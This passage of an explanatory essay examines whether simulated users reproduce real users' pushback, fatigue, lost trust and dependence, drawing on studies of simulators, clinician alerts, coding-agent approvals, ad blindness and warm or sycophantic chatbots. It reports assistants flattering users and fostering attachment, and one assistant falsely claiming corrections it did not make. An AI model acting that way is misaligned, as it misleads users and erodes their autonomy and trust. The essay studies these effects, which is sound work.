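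### Level and sensitivity

A simulated user's reactions can differ from a real user's in level, sensitivity, or both. The *level* is how often a reaction occurs overall. The *sensitivity* is how much that rate changes when the assistant behaves differently.

For training, a simulated user's sensitivity to changes in the assistant's behaviour matters more than the level of its ratings. The training algorithm only compares conversations with one another, so rating every conversation two points too high changes nothing. But if the ratings don't drop when the assistant behaves worse, training on them can't discourage the worse behaviour. Errors in level do more damage in testing, when a developer wants to know whether an assistant is good enough to release.

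Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured both properties on about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Huang compared the real user's next message with the one a simulator wrote at the same point. A language model labelled whether each message pushed back, for example by disputing the reply or insisting on the original position.

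| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| Sol 6.1 (OpenAI) | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |

Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back more than people did, regardless of whether it was contradicted or agreed with. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did distinguish between the two cases but pushed back far too often in both. A developer who checked only the overall rate of pushback would have preferred Luna to Opus 5.5. The Anthropic models wrote replies for only 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less certain. Huang could not reliably tell Haiku 4.5 apart from either Luna or the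 real users.

These simulators were mostly more argumentative than people, whereas the simulated customers on tau-bench were too accommodating. Simulated users are therefore not always too agreeable, although the two situations differ, since a customer wants the agent to do something and Huang's users had an opinion to defend.

Luna's behaviour did depend on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back on 21% of the challenges that a second model judged correct and 49% of those it judged incorrect. For endorsements, the figures were 16% and 58%. Real users' pushback rates rose much less, from 19% to 24% for challenges and from 7% to 12% for endorsements. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

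In a similar case from *MIMESIS*, an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected two missing commas, but its corrected sentences contained neither comma. The learner thanked it. Three leading chat models, each playing the learner, pointed out the inconsistency, while the *MIMESIS* simulator thanked the assistant as the learner had.

This unrealistic alertness may help with some delayed effects. The real learner went away with a false rule about commas and might discover the mistake months later, if at all. A simulated learner who objects immediately gives the developer an early warning, which a more realistic simulator would not. This works only for mistakes the simulator can recognise. It wouldn't help the man who bought the wrong vacuum cleaner, because neither he nor the simulator could have told from the reply whether the machine would cope with his dog's hair.

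Huang also tried two ways to make Luna more realistic. Showing it how real users had replied in similar situations lowered its pushback to about 24%, closer to the human level, but Luna still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a realistic difference between the two. Luna's pushback fell from 57% to 41% when the assistant endorsed a position that the judging model considered incorrect, but fell only slightly when the assistant made a challenge that the judging model considered wrong. Luna may simply have been following the instruction, which named the behaviour that Huang was measuring.

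The result for Luna depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often restated its request with phrases like "I meant", and the labelling model did not label this as pushback. If every such message counted, Luna would be about as sensitive as real users. Another language model checked 40 of these messages, and its labels suggested that roughly half were insistence. Counting only that half would narrow the gap between Luna and real users without closing it. Labels from one alternative judging model showed no gap in a sample of 100 conversations. No human labelled any messages under Huang's definitions. The assistant's stance was also not assigned at random, so the conversations with challenges may have differed from the others in other ways.

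### Participants and their simulated twins

According to Huang, one study found similar slopes for people and their simulated twins. A slope here is how much one thing changes when another changes, so similar slopes would mean that the twins were about as sensitive as the people. That would count against the premise, at least for the reactions the study measured.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side about four topics, for at least two minutes each, and then ranked the models. GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted an AI to behave.

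Some of the slopes relate a trait of the assistant to its ranking. An automatic grader scored the assistants' messages for sycophancy, and among people, more sycophantic assistants had better odds of coming first (an odds ratio of 1.18, where anything above 1 means the trait helped). The twins did not differ significantly from people on this. They also shared people's liking for specific answers and for longer ones, but not their mild liking for *relationship-seeking* assistants, which present themselves as companions more than as tools.

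Kirk and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy on one side of a conversation predicted sycophancy on the other side a turn later, using conversations with at least three user messages. When the assistant's score was one point higher, the user's next message scored 0.057 points higher, for both people and simulated twins. But assistants responded differently to the two groups, becoming more sycophantic after a sycophantic message from a person (a slope of 0.151) and less sycophantic after one from a twin (−0.084).

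The twins did not reproduce how people's relationship-seeking responded to the assistant's. People became a little warmer after the assistant did (0.074), while the twins showed no significant response (−0.016). Of everything the study measured, growing warmer in response to warmth comes closest to the beginnings of attachment. The twins were also much warmer from the start, averaging 4.43 on the ten-point scale against 2.22 for people, and their warmth depended mainly on how warm they had been the turn before.

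These slopes capture time only as the order of messages in a conversation lasting a few minutes. Participants began a new conversation for each topic, and the whole experiment took them 52 minutes on average. The agreement on sycophancy therefore shows that twins can share people's immediate taste for flattery, but not whether twins and people would tire of it, or come to rely on it, at the same rate.

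A digital twin that rewards flattery just as people do still doesn't capture flattery's delayed effects, because the people it copies give their judgements before those effects appear. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences had made their models more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking, and that participants rewarded both traits. They warn that these traits may have harmful long-term consequences, which their experiment did not measure.

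The twins were much worse at imitating particular people than at reproducing the overall ranking. When they held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite model as their human counterpart in 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time, which Kirk and colleagues used as a benchmark. The twins also favoured whichever model came first in their input, ranking the first model best in 44.9% of cases and the last model best in 7.2%. Being right on average may not be enough for a simulator that has to track one user's personal state over a month.

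The two-year gap gives some evidence of how real judges change. The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3% between 2023 and 2025. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. People's general wishes may be quite stable even when their habits change a lot. But it is easier to agree with one's own broad statement than to give an old reply the same score again, and the study didn't ask anyone to rescore old replies.

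### Change between sessions

None of these studies followed a real person and a simulated one from one session to the next. The tau-bench comparisons cover single customer-service conversations, Chen and Huang examined next messages, and the participants in *PRISM-X* finished in under an hour. *MIMESIS* compares its simulators with people on several benchmarks and then uses the simulators to train assistants, but states that its measures do not assess effects on user autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. It also does not test whether the trained assistants do better with human users.

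The case that simulated users miss changes between sessions therefore rests on their design. A simulator with fixed weights and an empty input at the start of each session is certain to miss them. The size and direction of the resulting error depend on how real people change. In the five-day chatbot study described earlier, participants' ratings of usefulness and closeness rose over the week, so a simulated user that kept giving its first-day ratings would have been too harsh. Evidence that simulators are too lenient within a conversation is no reason to expect them to be too lenient across many conversations.

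Comparisons within conversations suggest that stored state alone would often not be enough. In *PRISM-X*, the assistant's warmth was in the twin's input, but the twin failed to respond to it. Luna could read that the assistant had agreed with its user, but argued anyway. A simulator with a perfect record of thirty evenings of praise might likewise respond as if it were the first evening.

The evidence on training data is mixed. With the purpose-built simulators that *MIMESIS* tested, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of its rate with human users, while with every off-the-shelf model the gap was at least 14.9 points. But in the study by Zhou and colleagues, four specialised simulators scored no better than ordinary chat models on the overall index, and sometimes much worse. Both results concern behaviour within a conversation. Better examples of single conversations can teach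 a model how an annoyed person writes, but they contain no record of how a pleased person becomes annoyed over several days.

The premise is therefore right about standard simulators between sessions, but too sweeping about what they can do within one. Simulated users can refuse, argue and lose interest, and some do so more often than people. But they frequently react at the wrong time or for the wrong reason, so a developer can't assume that their reactions reflect what the assistant has done to the user.

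## Fatigue and lost trust

Researchers have measured in some detail two ways that repeated use changes people. *Fatigue* is a loss of attention or patience after repeated demands. *Lost trust* is a reduced willingness to rely on a source after bad experience with it.

Fatigue and lost trust depend on earlier exchanges, unlike dislike of a single reply. If the woman with the emails gets a rude answer, a fresh simulated user can dislike it too. But suppose the assistant asks her to confirm every comma it wants to change. By the fortieth request she is so fatigued that she clicks "yes" without reading, although she would have read the same request if it had been the only one that evening. A quiet evening would cure that fatigue, but it wouldn't restore her trust if she discovered that the assistant had approved an email promising a client something she shouldn't have promised. She would still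 read its suggestions closely and doubt even the good ones.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software alerts doctors when a drug may clash with an allergy or another drug, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two university hospitals in which doctors dismissed 2,280 of 2,455 alerts, or 93%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at another hospital dismissed 92% of 7,098 alerts.

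These rates don't prove fatigue, because a doctor may override a warning knowing that the patient already takes both drugs safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the worry that overriding becomes a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the warnings that matter. To show fatigue, researchers need evidence that people pay less attention to one warning because of the others they have received.

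Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for such evidence in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

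Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a rate of 20% would fall to 14%. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so general busyness does not explain the pattern. However, the study compares clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

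The evidence that clinicians respond less to a reminder over time is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that response to only one peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and response probably fell because by later in the season more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But the paper also cites a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians in Ancker's study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been tired of reminders before the six new ones appeared.

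A simulated doctor could consider the other reminders in the same visit, since a developer can put them all in its input, but it could not react to having dismissed the same reminder in March and again in May. When real clinicians had overridden a repeated reminder the first time, they overrode it again in 88% of later cases, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it.

### Permission requests from coding agents

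Many coding agents, which write and run code on a user's computer, ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure, like the doctors' override rates, doesn't prove fatigue. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of politeness.

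In a more informative test with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

There are reasons for caution about that decline. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the two percentages describe different people, and testers who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Fatigue within the session can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early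 in the session.

Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. Because the study only looked at cases of damage, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

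Each approval request, like each reminder to a doctor, may be reasonable by itself. But fatigue makes doctors accept fewer reminders and programmers approve more requests, because in each case the tired person takes the quickest way back to work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A developer therefore can't assume that fatigue will show up as a bad rating, and one who counted approvals as satisfaction would mistake exhausted users for happy ones.

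A simulated reviewer that considers each request separately reads the sixtieth as carefully as the first. In a test with such reviewers, an agent that asks about everything looks safe, and its constant requests appear to have no downside.

### Five confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured lost trust with a betting game. Participants saw 60 made-up questions, each with an AI system's answer and the system's stated confidence in it. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned the result.

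The researchers simulated the system, so they controlled its mistakes. Normally it was right 70% of the time and its confidence was reliable, with every answer above 55% confidence right and every answer below 45% wrong. A control group saw only questions answered this way. Another group saw ten of them, then five that the system got wrong with at least 70% confidence, and then 45 more normal ones. The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the other group bet 5.

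The researchers then varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

A single mistake had no statistically reliable effect on bets. After five mistakes, participants were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group in the last twenty questions, with no sign of recovery, even though by then they could tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well (90% correct, compared with 92%). Further mistakes did not reduce bets any more, but earnings continued to fall.

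Some of this caution was reasonable. The control group had never seen the system give a wrong answer with high confidence, while the others had seen it happen several times in a row. A judge who forgets those mistakes loses useful information about the system.

The distrust also spread from one subject to another. In another version of the game, the confident mistakes affected only one of two subjects, trivia or maths. Afterwards, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants who saw five right answers given with low confidence also bet less than the control group, but the reduction was smaller than after confident mistakes.

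Dhuliawala and colleagues then built statistical models to predict each bet. One, which resembles a judge without a memory, used only the system's current confidence and was off by 2.9 cents on average, hardly better than guessing the same amount every time (3.2 cents). Another model of the same type, which resembles a judge with a memory, also used a summary of the participant's earlier bets and decisions and was off by 2.0 cents. Only part of the improvement comes from tracking changes in trust, because the most useful input, the participant's average bet so far, also identifies people who are simply cautious with money.

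The game took less than seven minutes on average, so the slow recovery lasted for dozens of questions, not weeks. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Longer studies in realistic conditions are less common. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers using an AI decision aid at work, notes that earlier studies had rarely examined repeated interaction and had mostly used hypothetical or low-stakes scenarios.

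### How Google measured ad blindness

Google has measured a similar loss among its search users over months. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, which the company's researchers call *ads blindness*. They also found *ads sightedness*, where seeing good advertisements makes people more willing to look at them.

Internet companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which some users get the current version, A, and others get the new one, B. Suppose B shows more ads. Clicks may rise immediately because there is more to click on, but users gradually learn to ignore them, and a short test ends before they have learned much. With invented numbers, the extra ads might raise clicks by 5% at once, while users' readiness to click falls by 8% over three months. A one-week test would show a gain of nearly 5%, but after three months clicks would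 be 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of their original level, a loss of 3.4%.

Running the test for longer does not solve the problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect of a change also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. These variations can be larger than the learned effect, and the researchers found that correcting for them afterwards was practically impossible.

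Their first solution was to add a *post-period*, in which both groups got identical treatment again after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked must then have come from their earlier experience. The researchers also treated both groups identically at the start, to check that they were alike.

The post-period gives a result only at the end, so the researchers added another group to track users' learning during the experiment. Each day they showed version B to different users from a large pool who otherwise saw A. On any day, then, two groups saw version B, one after weeks of seeing it and the other with almost no experience of it.

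In the symbols introduced earlier, let $a$ be version B and $g$ be a user's readiness to click. The difference between the two groups is then approximately

$$g(a, h_t) - g(a, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the state of a user accustomed to version A. This is the change in the judge, with the effect of the page itself removed. A simulated user that starts every episode fresh is always in the group that changes daily, so it never shows this difference.

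The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. This makes ads blindness more like lost trust than fatigue, because better ads could make people more willing to look.

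As a result, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order. From 2011, the ranking accounted for an ad's long-term effect and gave more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. Google also cut the number of ads in smartphone search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They accept that short tests might suggest that more ads mean more money, but call that idea misguided in the long run. They were Google employees describing their own work, although a company has little reason to halve its ads on weak evidence.

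Google also fitted models that predict users' long-term response from ad quality, which it could measure immediately. A judge with no memory of earlier episodes can therefore be useful if long studies have first established which immediate qualities predict later behaviour. But each of Google's studies usually took about three months and supplied only one data point for the models. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the page design much harder to model than changes in the ads.

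### When dissatisfied users leave

People sometimes asked Hohnhold and colleagues whether their results reflected only an unusual kind of user. Google told users apart by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so a study lasting months could follow only people who kept theirs. The researchers replied that ad quality reliably predicted the changes they measured, and that there was no obvious reason why ad quality would predict a bias in cookies.

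But ad quality could affect who remains. If poor ads drive away the people who mind them most, the remaining users will click more than the original group would have, and the study would have understated the damage.

*Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* provides evidence that people use a website less after seeing intrusive ads on it. In three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering 10 million people, visits, searches and clicks fell by as much as 6% among those who had seen such ads, and the reduction continued over sixty days.

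People who stop using a product also stop rating it. *Survivorship* is the distortion that results when only those who remain are counted. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. In January, 60 users rate an assistant 9 and 40 rate it 5, so the average is 7.4.
2. The assistant gets worse, and every user's opinion of it falls by one point.
3. The 40 less satisfied users, who would now rate it 4, leave.
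4. In February, the remaining 60 rate it 8, so the average has risen by 0.6 points.

If everyone had stayed, the average would have fallen to 6.4. In general, the average rises if everyone's opinion drops by less than the share who leave multiplied by the original gap between those who stay and those who leave. In the example, that product is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, more than the one-point drop.

Survivorship can also lower the average even though nothing has got worse, because satisfied people may leave once the assistant has solved their problem.

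A developer who counts users as well as ratings would notice that 40 had left, unless 40 new ones had replaced them. The new users have had no bad experiences yet, so their ratings resemble those of fresh simulated users. Simulated users don't leave between tests, so their ratings avoid survivorship bias, but the developer also can't learn from departures that something is wrong. A preference model or user simulator fitted to February's data will reproduce the tastes of the 60 people who stayed.

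### Whether real ratings would show the decline

Developers also collect ratings from real people, and these are enough to reveal a loss of trust if the developer follows the same people over time. In the example above, this would show that each of the 60 remaining users' ratings fell from 9 to 8 and that the other 40 users are missing from the February records. The five-day chatbot study could detect rising ratings because its participants filled in the same scales after every session.

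Ratings that only compare replies within the same episode do not show a decline in trust. Suppose a user would give two replies 8 and 6 in her first week. By the tenth week she trusts the assistant less and would give the same two 5 and 3. If the developer asks which she prefers, she is as likely as before to choose the first. A preference model depends only on differences between scores, so it can't detect a loss of trust that lowers both scores equally.

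Scores out of ten don't necessarily help, because the training algorithm described earlier only compares conversations on the same task. If lost trust lowers all of their scores by three points, the algorithm adjusts the assistant just as before. Comparing average scores from the first and tenth weeks would show the decline, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

Lost trust can affect some replies more than others. Someone who has been misled by confident answers may start to choose cautious ones instead. A preference model fitted to those choices would capture her liking for cautious wording but not the mistakes that caused it. An assistant trained against that model could then satisfy her by sounding less certain while making just as many mistakes.

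## Dependence

*Dependence* means that a person keeps relying on something, or relies on it more, without getting more benefit or enjoyment from it. Some users, for example, keep returning to an assistant they no longer enjoy much. Dependence can be even harder to detect from ratings than lost trust, because a dependent user stays, answers the survey and may still give good marks.

### Liking and wanting

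Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually occur together, as when someone enjoys a café and goes back. But someone who has smoked for twenty years may hardly enjoy cigarettes and still dread a long flight without them.

Suppose the woman with the emails rates her assistant 9 in the first week and wouldn't mind if it stopped working for an evening. In the fourth week she rates it 7, but she now opens it before she has finished her first sentence, and an outage spoils her evening. Her ratings record a slight drop in satisfaction but don't measure how an outage would affect her.

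In the symbols used earlier, an episode rating $g(a_t, h_t)$ mostly reports liking, because the question is how the session went. Wanting, which we can write as $w(h_t)$, shows mainly between sessions, in how soon she comes back and how she feels if she can't. The warning sign is

$$g(a, h_t) \le g(a, h_1) \quad \text{while} \quad w(h_t) > w(h_1)$$

so a researcher has to measure both at least twice. Asking "Would you use this again?" after one session does touch on wanting, but a yes on the first day may only mean that the help was good.

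### A month with warm and reserved assistants

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured both liking and wanting over four weeks. Its 2,028 participants, UK adults who matched the census in age, gender and race, talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated UK policy. The AI remembered earlier conversations with half of the participants. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

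The main treatment was how hard the AI tried to build a relationship. A relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers controlled this by changing the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. They collected pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one reserved, and fitted a list of numbers $v$, called a steering vector. Adding $v$ to the activations makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved ones more likely. During a conversation, the activations $x$ at one layer became

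$$x' = x + \lambda v$$

with $\lambda$ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each participant. At 0 the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, behaved as usual.

Steering the model with a vector gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't undo it by asking. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different manner halfway through, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, the vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$, a slightly wider range of $\lambda$ than the participants encountered. People with warm assistants therefore probably also got more flattery, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

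Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 after each conversation. In the first session, they rated the warm versions (positive $\lambda$) 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones (negative $\lambda$). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Habituation to warmth accounts for only about half of that change, with ratings of the warm versions falling by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from ratings of the reserved versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session as people got used to them.

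Averaged over the month, the warm versions led by 7.4 points for engagingness and 5.4 for likeability. They had no reliable lead in helpfulness (0.2 points), and that didn't change over time. Emotional conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging than the policy debates, but this lead wore off. Over the whole month, they had no reliable lead in engagingness and were 4.3 points less helpful. Whether the AI remembered earlier conversations made no difference to any of these ratings.

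The warm versions stayed ahead of the reserved ones throughout. A developer who asked only on the twentieth day would still have preferred the warm versions, but by a smaller margin. If both trends had continued linearly, the lead would have disappeared about 11 sessions later, but they may equally have levelled off, as Google users' responses to advertisements did.

### Sadness on Fridays

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They call this measure *separation distress*. It was 6.0 points higher with warm assistants and rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, plus another 0.6 points per week for each unit of $\lambda$.

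Participants' sense that the AI understood them, by contrast, fell by 1.7 points per week across all versions and by another 0.5 for each unit of $\lambda$, although it was on average 10.3 points higher with warm assistants. Kirk and colleagues emphasise this decline because falling excitement alone would be no cause for concern. Excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment grows, but the couple usually come to understand each other better.

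The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most of it came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. The same sentence then described a bigger loss than it had on the first Friday, so some of the extra sadness may have been a response to losing access permanently. That can't explain the gap between warm and reserved assistants, since both groups lost access at the same time. But the prospect of a permanent loss may have revealed an attachment that had existed since the first week.

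The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour, by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single conversation. However, people with warm assistants were not reliably more likely to do so than people with reserved ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. The task therefore gives better evidence about the effect of a month of contact than about the effect of warmth, but participants were not randomly assigned between the month-long and single-conversation trials.

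After the month, users of warm assistants rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than users of reserved ones did. In the single-conversation trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

Most of these effects were strongest at a moderate dose. Engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to rate 100 assistants released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The ratings rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median assistant from 2025 corresponded to $\lambda = 0.28$, slightly closer to the peak than to zero.

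### No measurable gain in health

Participants also filled in established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection before and after the month. Emotional health did not differ between people with warm and reserved assistants (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05), and social health did not differ reliably (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects, good or bad. Warm assistants slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this effect faded over the month.

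People who talked about their emotions ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. Compared with the single-conversation trial, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a possible benefit but were not directly harmed, though this again relies on comparing the two trials.

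Averages can hide people who change in different directions, so the researchers estimated each participant's trend in liking and in wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people whose wanting rose as their liking fell fit the pattern of dependence. This is not a diagnosis, because the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. Warm assistants made the pattern more common by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. Warm assistants combined with emotional topics led to one extra person in every 11, compared with reserved assistants and policy debates. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm assistant would probably have shown it with a reserved one too.

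### Three weeks of flattering advice

The flattery research described earlier also examines users' other relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what support they wanted from an AI and from someone close to them. People wanted understanding and encouragement much more from the person, and practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and 0.73 higher for encouragement, the kinds of support people had wanted more from someone close to them. It scored no higher for practical advice.

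A single conversation could change what people expected of others. In the third study, with 592 participants, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

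People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). The difference appeared early and persisted, and it does not seem to have grown with every conversation. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions, mentioned earlier, was also lower, with a similar effect size (5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, or 0.20 standard deviations).

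The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group, felt about as well understood by them and was no less willing to consider that they might be wrong. Emotional wellbeing did not differ reliably between the three AI groups. The people without an AI answered only the first and last surveys, so there is no weekly record of how satisfaction changes without one.

Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study felt increasingly well understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral AI, and more steeply so with the sycophantic one, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' UK trial that feeling declined. The policy debates in the UK trial are unlikely to be the reason, because Kirk and colleagues report a decline in all conditions, including the emotional conversations. The two studies also used different models, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants after every conversation,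 while Kirk and colleagues asked once a week. Neither study tested whether either difference explains the conflicting results.

The preference for flattery comes from the fifth study, in which 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three versions and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The participants had not taken part in the three-week study, so the result describes first impressions.

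### One trial with two sets of results

Two papers report on a single randomised trial run with OpenAI. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The trial had no comparison group without AI.

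*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The assigned conditions had no overall effect on these outcomes. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more than the trial required tended to have worse outcomes, as did those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it. The researchers did not assign these differences, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round.

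Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, also looked at whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could name both a chatbot and a human. Over the same month, the share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

Here the assigned topic did matter.

| Assigned topic | Chose a chatbot, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
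|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of using a chatbot was evidently not enough by itself to change the preference, since the non-personal group's preference hardly changed. The free-choice group gained almost as much interest in chatbots as the personal group, although only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. This fits the argument in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), an essay from the same research group, that people rarely set out to get comfort from an AI. They come for something routine, mention a worry, get a kind reply and are more likely to come back with the next worry. The woman with the emails could start this way by asking about a comma.

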